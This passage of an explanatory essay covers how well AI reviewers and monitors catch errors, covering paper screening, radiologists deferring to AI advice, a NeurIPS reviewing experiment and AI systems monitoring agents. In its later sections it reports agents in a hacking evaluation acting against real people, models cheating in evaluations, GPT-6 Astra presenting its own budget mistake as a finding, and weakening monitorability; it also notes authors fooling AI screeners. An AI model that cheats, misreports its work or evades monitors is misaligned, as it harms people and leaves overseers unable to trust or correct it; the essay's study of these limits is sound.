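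The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how large the shared blind spot is for current models. There is some reason to expect one, because an agent that checks its work before finishing will correct the mistakes it can recognize, and a similar model may well miss many of those that remain. A screener from another developer should help, as long as the two models weren't trained on much the same data. Planted errors are only a partial test, because people plant errors they can think of. The AAAI organizers tested their system by planting errors in published papers.

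Another risk is that someone may deliberately try to fool the AI reviewer. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) reports that this has been a problem for tools that check research papers. In a screening system, an author who learned to get past the model would avoid human review.

### People checking the AI's answer

Companies often respond to these problems by having a person check the AI's conclusion. This check is less useful if the person tends to agree with whatever the AI says. In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly, regardless of experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 45%.

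Expert reviewers therefore caught fewer than half of the planted mistakes. The experiment used far more wrong suggestions than a good system would make, and it isn't clear which way this affected the result. Frequent errors might have made the radiologists suspicious, while rare ones make it harder to stay alert. Either way, adding reviewers would not help much if they all saw the AI's answer first. A reviewer who writes down a judgement before seeing the AI's is harder to mislead, but has to do the full review and so saves no time.

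Most reviewers in the AAAI survey said the AI's comments had not changed their minds, which points to the opposite failure. They had to assess the paper themselves and already had opinions, whereas the radiologists had a single suggested answer in front of them. The way an organization presents the AI's work may matter as much as its quality.

NeurIPS, another large AI conference, designed an experiment for 2026 that addresses this directly. Some participating reviewers use AI with minimal guidance and others with a more structured procedure. Senior committee members then assess the reviews without knowing how the reviewer worked. The organizers log everything the reviewers type and all the model's answers, which should show whether reviewers question the model's claims or copy them. The experiment would be even more informative if the organizers inserted known errors into the AI's answers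 and counted how many the reviewers noticed.

### AI that monitors AI

AI developers have less choice about automated review than conferences do, because their agents produce more than people can read. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post about a letter from UK AISI to the British prime minister, reports that about 30,000 AI agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform. Spending one minute on each would take one person 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. At OpenAI, each researcher directed half an eight-hour day of agent work per working day in January and almost six eight-hour days by November. A diligent researcher could perhaps have read most of that work in January, but had no realistic chance of doing so by November.

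Developers therefore typically have one AI system monitor another's actions and written reasoning, as UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains. A monitor can stop an agent in the middle of a task, which no human reader could do for thousands of agents at once. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest tests after agents in one of its hacking evaluations took action against real people, and added real-time monitoring before resuming.

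AI also helps with safety evaluations, and METR's automated review of GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases of cheating. AI is less dependable at interpreting results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. GPT-6 Astra set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A safety evaluator who accepted that report would have concluded that the models were weaker than they were. Hong and colleagues note that somebody still has to evaluate such work and fix each mistake. But they also dropped basic chart-making from their tests because a model could now do it acceptably most of the time, and their organization has partly automated it.

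Automated monitoring also depends on the monitored system leaving usable evidence. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties that make this possible in UK AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models. They found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected when it warned about the problem in May. A monitor that catches 90% of misbehavior in this year's agents may therefore catch a smaller share in next year's. People would have to measure its miss rate again for each new model, and the work grows as releases become more frequent.
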